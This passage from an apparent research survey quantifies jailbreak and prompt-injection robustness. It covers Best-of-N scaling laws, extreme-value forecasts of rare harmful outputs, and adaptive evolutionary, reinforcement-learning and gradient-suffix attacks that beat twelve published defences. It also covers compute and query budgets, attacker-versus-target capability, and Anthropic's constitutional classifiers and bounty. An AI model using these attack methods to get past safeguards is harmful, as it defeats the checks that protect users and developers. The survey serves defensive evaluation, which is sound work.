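where $S(N)$ is the share of requests broken within $N$ tries, and $A$ and $s$ are constants for each model. When nearly all requests have fallen, $-\log S$ is almost equal to $1-S$, the share still unbroken.

To derive the law, we need a description of how $p$ varies from request to request. A common choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}/B(a,b)$, where $B(a,b)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The number $a$ controls how many requests have $p$ near zero, and a smaller $a$ means more of them. The share still unbroken after $N$ tries is the average of $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution:

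$$F(N) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N \, \frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)} \, dp = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(a+b+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)} \, N^{-a}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $N$, the second ratio is close to $N^{-a}$.

The exponent comes from how $p$ is distributed near zero. After $N$ tries, nearly every request with $p$ well above $1/N$ has succeeded, and most of those with $p$ well below it have not. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with $p$ under $1/N$. Near zero, the density of $p$ is roughly proportional to $p^{a-1}$, so integrating it from 0 to $1/N$ gives a share proportional to $N^{-a}$.

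With $a=0.3$, halving the unbroken share takes about ten times as many tries, and a hundredfold increase in tries divides it by $100^{0.3}$, or about four. If 40% of the requests remain unbroken after 100 tries, about 10% will remain unbroken after 10,000.

The distribution doesn't have to be Beta. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that any distribution whose density behaves like $p^{s-1}$ near zero produces a power law with exponent $s$. They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies that shape near zero. This explains why one model in the 2024 data, Llama 3 8B, broke the pattern. It had no requests with $p$ so close to zero, jailbreaks succeeded on every request within the permitted number of tries, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

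Some of the difference in difficulty seems to come from the requests themselves. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests for each model by how many tries they took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. Franco saw a similar difference in attacks that revise a request after each refusal. These attacks usually succeeded within one or two revisions, and further revisions added little.

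### Predicting large numbers of tries from small ones

A developer can't run 10,000 tries on every request before each release, so it would help to predict the result from a smaller test. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000. For text, their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that proved most vulnerable.

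Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, needed only 100 tries per request. They estimate $a$ from the number of successes on each request, start from the success rate measured at $n$ tries and extend it to $N$:

$$\hat S(N) = 1 - \bigl(1-S(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and $a$ is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 tries is $1-0.6\times 0.5$, or 70%. In the paper's tests, such predictions missed the true rate at 1,000 tries by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

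All such predictions depend on requests that never succeeded in the test. After 100 failures in a row, nobody can tell whether a request has a one in 1,000 or a one in a million chance of succeeding per try. The predictions therefore have to assume a shape for the distribution of these chances across requests, and their accuracy depends on that assumption.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the usual shape is wrong and that the exponent grows slowly with the number of tries. In his model, this happens because the difficulty of requests is roughly log-normal, with fewer extremely hard requests than in a Beta distribution. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, he measured an exponent that rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after hundreds. On two Qwen models, he also sampled 300 answers to each of 100 variations of every request, fitted the log-normal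 model to the results and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations with one answer each. His predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and those based on the Beta distribution by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

If the exponent does grow, a fixed power law will underestimate a persistent attacker's success, which fits the errors that Hughes and colleagues found. However, Biroli's evidence comes from models with at most nine billion parameters, and he produced most of the variations by adding noise inside the model instead of to the text.

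The judge is another source of error, and even a low error rate adds up over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then over 1,000 tries it will flag at least one harmless answer for 63% of requests, even if no jailbreak succeeds. Biroli had people check 500 answers from one of his models without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with only 14% of the jailbreaks reported by his main judge and 79% of those reported by a second, stricter judge. His predictions also held up under the stricter judge, but the success rates changed a lot. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one family of attacks scored 96.0% with a judge that matched keywords and 2.7% with a language model that followed a detailed marking scheme. Hughes and colleagues read their flagged answers by hand, which was probably worth the effort.

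### Failures that appear only at the scale of millions of users

In Best-of-N, one attacker makes all the tries. A popular chatbot also receives so many different questions from many people that a failure too rare to appear in testing may still happen every day. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does.

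Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures before release. They measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did. They can often calculate the chance of a particular answer directly from the model's token probabilities, so they can measure the elicitation probability even of a query that has never succeeded. Good-Turing estimation lacks this information because it counts only what has already appeared.

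The riskiest queries matter most, so Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and extrapolate from them. Let $p_n$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They convert it to a score, $\psi_n = -\log(-\log p_n)$, and fit a straight line

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = u\,\psi_n + v,$$

with constants $u$ and $v$. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare maxima. In many situations the upper end of a distribution takes one of a few standard shapes, and for one of them, the Gumbel distribution, this relation is a straight line.

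On this line, every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a chance of $10^{-4}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of $10^{-3}$. Then $-\log_{10} p_n$ has gone from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.25 and then about 1.69, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should have a chance of about 2%, while a developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would have seen nothing worse than 0.1%.

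Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution.

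The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the predictions were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large misses were on tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was always under 0.02. The predictions are much less useful to a developer for telling whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion than for telling whether a query will succeed half the time.

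Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and looked for a telling keyword. The method's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and it correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

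The method assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive after release. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their queries to the model. They suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic and using the highest elicitation probability so far to gauge how close the model is to a failure.

### When added text makes growth exponential

In the power law, some requests are almost perfectly safe, and these hold down the average success rate. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker adds text that makes every request less safe. The paper calls this prompt injection, but the attacker here is the user, so it is a jailbreak.

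Let $P$ be the chance that the model answers a given request safely on one try. The chance that $k$ independent tries are all safe is $P^k$, and the unbroken share is its average over requests. Halder and colleagues assume that $P$ has a highest possible value, $\hat p = e^{-\mu}$. They also assume that the share of requests with $P$ above $\hat p(1-\varepsilon)$ is about $c\,\varepsilon^{\nu}$ for small $\varepsilon$. From this they prove that, for large $k$,

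$$F(k) \approx c\,\Gamma(\nu+1)\, k^{-\nu} e^{-\mu k}.$$

Only requests very close to the upper limit survive many tries. A request at $\hat p(1-\varepsilon)$ has a chance of about $e^{-\mu k}e^{-\varepsilon k}$ of surviving $k$ tries, which is negligible compared with the chance for the safest requests unless $\varepsilon$ is around $1/k$ or smaller. The share of requests that close to the limit is proportional to $k^{-\nu}$, and the factor $e^{-\mu k}$ applies to all of them.

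If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, $\hat p$ is 1 and $\mu$ is 0. The exponential factor then disappears, leaving the earlier power law with $\nu$ in place of $a$. But if the added text lowers $\hat p$ to 0.99, the attack succeeds on even the safest request about once in 100 tries. After 1,000 tries, the exponential factor is below one in 20,000, and the attack has succeeded at least once on almost every request.

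Halder and colleagues also built a simplified model of text generation, based on the physics of spin glasses (magnets with disordered internal forces), to show how added text could have this effect. In this model, an answer is a string of plus and minus ones, and each prompt assigns every string an energy. Strings with low energy are more likely, and they fall into separate clusters, some of which count as unsafe. The added text acts as a pull towards the unsafe clusters. Some prompts stay almost perfectly safe when the pull is weak, but a strong pull gives every prompt some chance of an unsafe answer. Real language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens and don't assign energies in this way, so this is only a possible mechanism.

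The experiments used answers sampled from Llama and OLMo models, with and without added text from two known attack algorithms. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The line for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent sharply downwards under attack, as expected from the exponential factor, while the line for a stronger OpenAI model stayed nearly straight. The added text therefore speeds up the attack on some models, but the power law still holds for others.

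Biroli instead attributes the bend to the limited number of requests in any test. Once every request but the hardest has almost certainly succeeded, the average failure rate depends on that one request, and the chance of still failing on a single request always falls exponentially with the number of tries. He tested this by drawing smaller random sets from his 400 requests. The smaller the set, the earlier the bend appeared, as expected if the size of the test caused it.

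Biroli's explanation could also account for the results of Halder and colleagues, because a strong attack exhausts a fixed set of requests sooner. But he used random variations rather than their optimised text, so he hasn't ruled out a real change in the model. A larger set of requests would help decide between the two explanations. If the added text puts a minimum on every request's chance of success, the bend should stay in the same place as harder requests are added.

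### Tries that depend on one another

The calculations so far assume that each try is independent, as Feng and colleagues state openly. This assumption can fail even in a laboratory. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report finding such a failure in their own work. They had recorded 100 tries per request, but for one attack neither the prompt nor the model's way of choosing words varied, so they had made the same attempt 100 times. They corrected the fault, reran everything and now recommend counting the number of distinct answers.

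Dependence between tries can also make a defence look better or worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues compared two defences on the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B, with 100 tries at each of 100 requests. One defence, which asked the model to assess each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of tries, but 12 requests got through at least once. A separate classifier stopped only 95.6% of tries, but the failures were concentrated in 10 requests. If they had been spread evenly across the requests, almost all 100 would have got through at least once.

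The classifier always returns the same result for the same text, so resending a blocked request doesn't help. A model that assesses requests itself makes a new, partly random decision each time. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep screening separate from answering, though they did not measure the delay or needless refusals this might add. Separate screening doesn't fully solve the problem, because the classifier may return a different result if an attacker changes the text.

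On a commercial service, tries also depend on one another because the company can react to earlier ones. He and colleagues point out that companies limit how fast customers can send queries, and that repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or a closed account. OpenAI also makes its models stricter with risky users, which lowers $p$ as the attack goes on.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each failed try has a chance $q$ of getting the account closed. The attacker succeeds before that happens with probability

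$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}.$$

If $q$ is 1%, the requests in the table that succeed on one try in 10 eventually succeed 92% of the time. Those that succeed on one try in 1,000 do so 9% of the time, and the hardest do so 0.1% of the time. The average is 34% however long the attacker keeps trying, about the same as for 35 unhindered tries. An attacker with a supply of new accounts can keep going, but the main measure of effort is then the number of accounts used.

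The 1% is an illustration, and a constant $q$ probably understates the attacker's risk of being caught. Monitoring that covers a customer's whole history can easily connect hundreds of slightly altered copies of one request, so the risk should rise with each copy. Monitoring single accounts is much less effective against the rare failures that Jones and colleagues forecast, where thousands of people may each ask once. It does nothing for open-weight models, where only the attacker's hardware limits the number of tries.

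## The same defences and attacks tested with larger budgets

An attacker using Best-of-N ignores every refusal and tries again, but one who studies the refusals and adapts the attack can often succeed with far fewer queries. Many researchers who propose a defence test it only against static attacks, such as a published list of prompts that worked on older models. A defence can pass that test easily and still fail as soon as somebody designs an attack against it.

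### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. In the original tests, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Nasr and Carlini had earlier worked on extracting training text from ChatGPT.

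The defences work in four ways. Three add wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any text from outside sources. Three retrain the model on examples of attacks, and four use a classifier to screen what the model reads. The last two depend on information the attacker should not know. In one of these, a checking model is instructed to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If it fails to repeat the key, the text probably contains instructions that distracted it.

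The researchers chose from four kinds of attack, using whichever they expected to work best on each defence. In an evolutionary search, a language model writes new versions of an attack and the most promising ones go through to the next round. Reinforcement learning can train a language model to get better at attacking a particular defence. A program can also search for effective tokens using the target's gradients, which show how small changes in the input would affect its output. In the fourth kind, people write the attacks by hand.

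The gradient method has the longest history. In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that a gradient-based search could find a short suffix that made a model comply when added to a harmful request. Similar searches had beaten image classifiers reliably and with little effort. Researchers hoped for the same with language models, but these turned out to be harder to attack because text consists of separate tokens and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues, who used gradients on only one of the twelve defences, report that the original search needs about 256,000 queries to optimise a 20-token suffix.

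The adaptive attacks beat nearly every defence. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests from HarmBench against one of the prompt-wording defences and on 100% against one of the retrained models. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model retrained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% under static attacks to 96% under the evolutionary search.

Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles messages, calendars and travel. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The table gives the share of scenarios in which AgentDojo's own static attack succeeded, and the share in which the evolutionary search succeeded with up to 800 queries per scenario.

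| Defence added | Type | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Wording | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Wording | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
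| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added. Any new defence tested on that model with that attack would therefore have received a perfect score, even if it did nothing.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the wording defences add no robustness. That is plainly true for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. The researchers ran the search only once per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs, so someone would need to repeat the test before relying on the difference.

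PIGuard did best on Gemini, but with it in place Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. The median successful search needed 46 queries with PIGuard and 13 without it, which is a real gain, though 46 is still not many. These medians leave out the searches that failed, so they understate the effort.

Knowing how the defence works also helped the attacker. With Llama 3.3 70B as the target, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model had no information about how MELON works, and in 95% when it had a full description. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker has this information, because designs tend to leak.

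The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested do not include systems in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text. Most of the attacks in their scenarios cannot succeed against such a system, because the injected text arrives too late to change what the agent does. But many useful tasks require an agent to read something before it can decide on the next step.

### A contest between people and a program

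For the human attacks, the researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an agent would come across, and watched its reasoning and actions as it read. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place, but they beat every challenge.

In 29 of the scenarios, the researchers could compare people with the evolutionary search. People succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. However, a scenario counted as a human success if anyone had beaten it, while the search had a single run. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search, so a typical contestant probably did worse than the search too.

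Success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded in one challenge without the PromptGuard classifier, and 23.8% succeeded with it. The classifier can hardly have made the attacks easier. The difference more likely reflects who was submitting and how much they had practised, and some contestants may have submitted the same attack repeatedly.

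Nasr and colleagues argue that automated attacks can show that a defence is weak, but not that it is strong. They advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, and then to release it in a form that others can easily attack. They also advise companies to tell their human testers exactly how the defence works. Researchers should check successful attacks themselves, because an attacking model rewarded by an automatic judge may learn to fool the judge instead of breaking the defence. In one test, the model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence.

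The team set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how hard it was. In their view, a defence that can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary processors is not secure in the way encryption is.

### Counting operations

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, are more willing to settle for a costly attack. They point out that real attackers have limited budgets and want a return on them, so a defence that makes an attack expensive enough is useful even if someone richer could get through. To compare attacks, they add up the computing operations of the target, of any attacking model and of the judge. Their main measure is the amount of computing needed to succeed on half of the requests:

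$$C_{50} = \min_{\lambda}\,\{\,\bar C(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\,\}$$

Here $R(\lambda)$ is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within $\lambda$ steps, and $\bar C(\lambda)$ is the average number of operations used per request by then. An attack that never succeeds on half the requests gets an infinite score.

An invented example shows why the choice of unit matters. One attacker works through a list of ready-made templates, and another has a language model rewrite the request after every refusal. Their success rates per request are as follows.

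| Tries allowed | Templates | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 100 | 60% | 90% |

Suppose a try takes 2 trillion operations with templates and 20 trillion with rewriting, because rewriting uses a second model. A budget of 20 trillion then allows ten tries with templates, for a 50% success rate, or one with rewriting, for 10%. At 200 trillion, both reach 60%. If the list of templates has run out by then, rewriting leads at larger budgets and reaches 90% at 2,000 trillion. Comparing the two at ten tries each would put rewriting ahead but hide that it used ten times as much compute. $C_{50}$, by contrast, favours templates and does not reflect results at larger budgets.

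Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three real attacks of these general kinds for up to ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, $C_{50}$ was 22.8 trillion operations for templates, 38.9 trillion for rewriting and 399.7 trillion for suffix search. By the tenth step, templates had succeeded on 94% of requests, rewriting on 97% and suffix search on 73%. Suffix searches normally run for hundreds of steps, so the 73% rate is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve with a longer search.

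On the smallest model in the same family, with half a billion parameters, suffix search needed only 20 trillion operations. The larger model needed twenty times as many, mostly because it has about 15 times as many parameters and so takes more computation to run. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this difference as evidence that size gives strong protection against attacks that need a lot of computation. The larger model did resist suffix search better, with the success rate falling from 99% to 73%, but for templates the rate only fell from 99% to 94%. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that without explicit safety training, larger models are not consistently more robust.

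Later training can also undo earlier safety work. Tulu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, has a public copy from each stage of its training. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests to the copy trained only on example answers. The rate rose to 67% after training on people's preferences and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, while $C_{50}$ fell by half.

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The ordinary version resisted rewriting attacks better at small budgets, and the safety-trained version did better only when the attacks used more computing. Suffix search succeeded on 67% of requests with the safety-trained version and 36% with the ordinary one. They suggest this is because the extra training used attacks in natural language, which machine-made suffixes do not resemble.

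Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four types of attack by computing operations and fitted a saturating exponential to the results. The simplest curve of this kind is

$$S(C) = S_{\max}\left(1-e^{-C/C_0}\right),$$

where $C$ is the computing spent, $S_{\max}$ is a ceiling and $C_0$ sets how quickly the attack approaches it. Two attacks change places when the faster one has the lower ceiling. With a ceiling of 60% and $C_0=10$, an attack has reached 38% at $C=10$, when a rival with a ceiling of 90% and $C_0=100$ has reached only 9%. At $C=300$ the rival leads by 86% to 60%.

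Wang and colleagues found that prompting attacks tend to use computing power more efficiently than attacks that optimise tokens, which agrees with the Qwen results. A fitted ceiling may not be a real limit, because the success rate of repeated sampling tends to rise slowly for a very long time, and in a short experiment it can appear to have levelled off.

### Counting queries

Outsiders don't know how many operations a closed model performs, and its owner sees an attacker's queries, not the attacker's computing bill. For both reasons He and colleagues give every attack the same number of queries to the target, $B$. They report the share of the $n$ requests on which the attack succeeds within that budget, and the average number of queries used:

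$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(B), \qquad \text{ATC}_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(B).$$

Here $s_i(B)$ is 1 if the attack succeeded on request $i$ and 0 if it did not, and $c_i(B)$ is the number of queries used on that request, counted as $B$ if the attack failed. With a budget of 10, if one request takes 2 queries, another takes 4 and a third fails, the average is $(2+4+10)/3$, or about 5.3. In the invented example, templates have the higher ASR@1 (30% against 10%), and rewriting has the higher ASR@10 (60% against 50%).

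He and colleagues retested eleven published attacks in this way, and several changed rank as the budget grew. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an attack that grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts beat Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% with five queries per request, but Best-of-N won by 96.0% to 91.5% with 100 queries.

In the same comparison, most of the complicated attacks did no better than simple ones. A set of eight handwritten templates succeeded on 90.7% of requests on average across five models, and only one automated attack did better with 100 queries. But those models were older or open-weight. In a separate test with different requests and a stricter judge, the same templates succeeded on 11% of requests for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

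The one automated attack that did better needed fewer than four queries per request on average, because another model rewrote each request, often several times, before the target saw it. He et al. therefore count calls to the attacking model separately from queries to the target. No attack that used an attacking model needed both the fewest queries and the fewest calls at every level of success. Saving one query would be worth many rewrites to an attacker who fears losing an account, but not to one who has the target's weights and can run it privately.

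Even with equal budgets, a ranking of attacks may hold only for one target model. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 attacks and ran them on ten models with the same requests and judge. On GPT-4, attacks that used the model's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for attacks that sampled independent variants. On GPT-5.1 the order was reversed, with attacks that used replies succeeding 26.8% of the time and those that sampled variants 50.9%. Fang and colleagues think that replies help an attacker only when a model's refusals reveal useful information. The average success rate on GPT-5.1 over all 30 attacks was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%, and people who want to misuse the model will choose from the most successful ones.

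### Discounting success by the queries used

A fixed budget treats success on the first query the same as success on the last one allowed. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, instead take something off for each additional query, because every query gives the company another chance to notice. Their score for $m$ requests is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\left\{0,\; S_i - c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right\},$$

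where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $K_i$ is the number of queries after the first, $N$ is the most that $K_i$ can be and $c$ is the size of the penalty. They set $c$ to 0.2, so a success on the last permitted query is worth 0.8.

The calculations for the invented example assume that every success between two rows of the table came at the later row. With a budget of ten tries, templates succeed on 30% of requests at the first try and another 20% at the tenth, so they score $30+20\times0.8$, or 46%. Rewriting scores $10+50\times0.8$, or 50%. With a harsher penalty of 0.5, templates lead by 40% to 35%. If the budget then grows to 100 tries, rewriting leads again, by 75% to 55%. The score thus depends on how dangerous the person choosing $c$ believes an extra query to be, and the value of 0.2 is only a convention.

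Menon and Cheng tested a suffix search with a budget of 250 steps and a rewriting attack with a budget of 20 steps on three open-weight models. The discount lowered the suffix search's scores by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points and the rewriting attack's scores by 3.4 to 12 points. The rewriting attack always used all 20 steps, so it received the largest possible discount on all three models, which reduced its scores to exactly four-fifths of the undiscounted ones.

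A more serious problem is that $N$ differed between attacks. A success after 20 queries loses a fifth of its value if $N$ is 20 but about a thousandth if $N$ is 250, even though the two look the same to the company watching. Using the same $N$ for all attacks would fix this, provided that a step meant the same thing in each.

### The attacker's own ability

None of these budgets accounts for how good the attacker is. Ehghaghi et al. and He et al. both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the attacking model for rewriting, while the search that broke the twelve defences used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller model costs less per call but may write worse attacks, so some of the low-ranked methods might do much better with a stronger one.

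Panfilov and colleagues had language models of many sizes attack one another, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, using methods that imitate a human red-teamer. More capable models made better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than its attacker. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The attacks worked best when the attacker did well on the exam's social science questions, which suggests that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge.

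They fitted a relation between success and the gap in capability. If $S$ is the attack success rate, and $a$ and $t$ are the shares of exam questions that attacker and target answer correctly, then for a given target

$$\log\frac{S}{1-S} = \alpha + \beta\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}\right).$$

The constant $\beta$ is the strength of the effect, and $\alpha$ sets the success rate when attacker and target have the same exam score. With invented values of $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1.5$, an attacker who scores 80% on the exam succeeds 81% of the time against a target that scores 60%. The success rate falls to 50% against a target that also scores 80%, and to 9% against one that scores 95%.

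Human testers are in that attacker's position, because their ability stays about the same from year to year while the models improve. If the relation holds, people working unaided will eventually find very few jailbreaks. Models already in use will also become easier to jailbreak, because the best freely available attacking model keeps getting stronger.

The prediction for people is much less certain than the trend among models. An exam score is a crude way to compare a person with a language model, and a skilled tester knows things about safeguards that MMLU-Pro does not cover. In the 2025 contest, people as a group still beat a search run by one of the strongest models of the time, and people can also use such models as assistants. The relation fits best for a single attacker who relies on conversation. Developers seem to expect to need more than that, since OpenAI has trained its own model,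 GPT-Red, to attack other models.

In a 2026 article in Nature Communications, Hagendorff and colleagues gave four reasoning models a set of instructions and had each one try to jailbreak nine target models through conversation, without further help. They report an overall success rate of 97.14% on 70 harmful requests. That is 68 of the 70, so they seem to have counted a request as a success if any attacker got any target to comply. The success rate for a particular attacker against a particular target would be lower. Even so, once the instructions exist, running such an attack takes a person almost no time or expertise.

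### Costs that do not appear in any of these counts

None of the measures includes the work of writing those instructions. *Risk Under Pressure* rates templates as the attack that takes the least effort, but the templates come from methods that Wei and colleagues collected and tested in 2023. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) gives the extreme case of a table of ready-made jailbreaks. Producing an attack from the table needs no computing, so its effort would be zero if measured by counting operations.

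In practice, expert jailbreaks often end up as reusable templates. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced red-teamers who had been attacking deployed safeguards, some for Anthropic's bug bounty and others for the British and American government institutes. Applying one to a new request means filling in its template, which doesn't require a language model.

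An attack's cost per use can include the cost of inventing the method, spread over the number of times an attacker can use it. If finding the method costs $I$ and each of $n$ uses costs $r$, the cost per use is $I/n + r$. A jailbreak that took $10,000 of work to find and costs 10 cents to run comes to $1,000.10 per use if the developer blocks it after ten uses, and $1.10 if it lasts for 10,000. The 2024 paper argues that ready-made templates are therefore worth less to an attacker, because newer models are likely to resist them.

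Calculating the sum requires knowing $I$, which researchers rarely record. The contest organisers counted submissions and tokens, and their published comparison with the search is in queries. It excludes the hours that 500 people spent thinking between submissions and the years over which some of them had learned what to try.

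## Anthropic's safety classifiers: from volunteer testers to automated search

Anthropic estimated how many hours people spent attacking its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Paid testers, members of the public and a government research team have attacked versions of this system. Their results show how one defence performs as attackers put in more effort and change their methods.

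### From written rules to a running score

Constitutional classifiers are named after a constitution, here a list of written rules about what the model may discuss. In the chemistry examples in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the rules permit explaining how household chemicals behave and forbid helping to purify restricted ones. Without a list of permitted subjects, the classifiers would block too many harmless questions.

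Anthropic uses a model that it has not trained to refuse to write questions and answers on every subject in the rules. Software then translates and paraphrases this text or rewrites it in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model generates further attacks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results and on harmless material from contractors. If a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples.

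The input classifier reads the user's message. Besides harmful questions, it looks for attempts to agree on a code that would make Claude's answer look innocent. The output classifier reads the answer while Claude is still writing, so it has to judge an unfinished text. Let $y$ be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let $p_t$ be the classifier's estimate, after $t$ tokens, of the chance that $y$ is 1. For an answer of $T$ tokens, training reduces

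$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\,y\log p_t+(1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\bigr],$$

which is small when the estimates are right from early on. (The full formula has a second term for predicting ordinary text.) In use, the system cuts the answer off as soon as $p_t$ passes a threshold. It cannot undo that decision, so a single high estimate is enough to block an answer. To match this, training gradually replaces $p_t$ with the highest estimate so far.

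The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, too much for a real product. An improved version, built on a smaller model, had a much longer list of permitted subjects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports a test of this version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

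Those figures are for rules that cover only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 10,000 prompts were also static attacks, so the 95% does not measure how well the classifiers would do against people who study them and adapt.

### The private bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic first paid people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and some newcomers, and offered up to $15,000 per report. Each participant looked for a single technique that would make Claude answer ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. Participants knew how the system was built and, for most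 of the programme, could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

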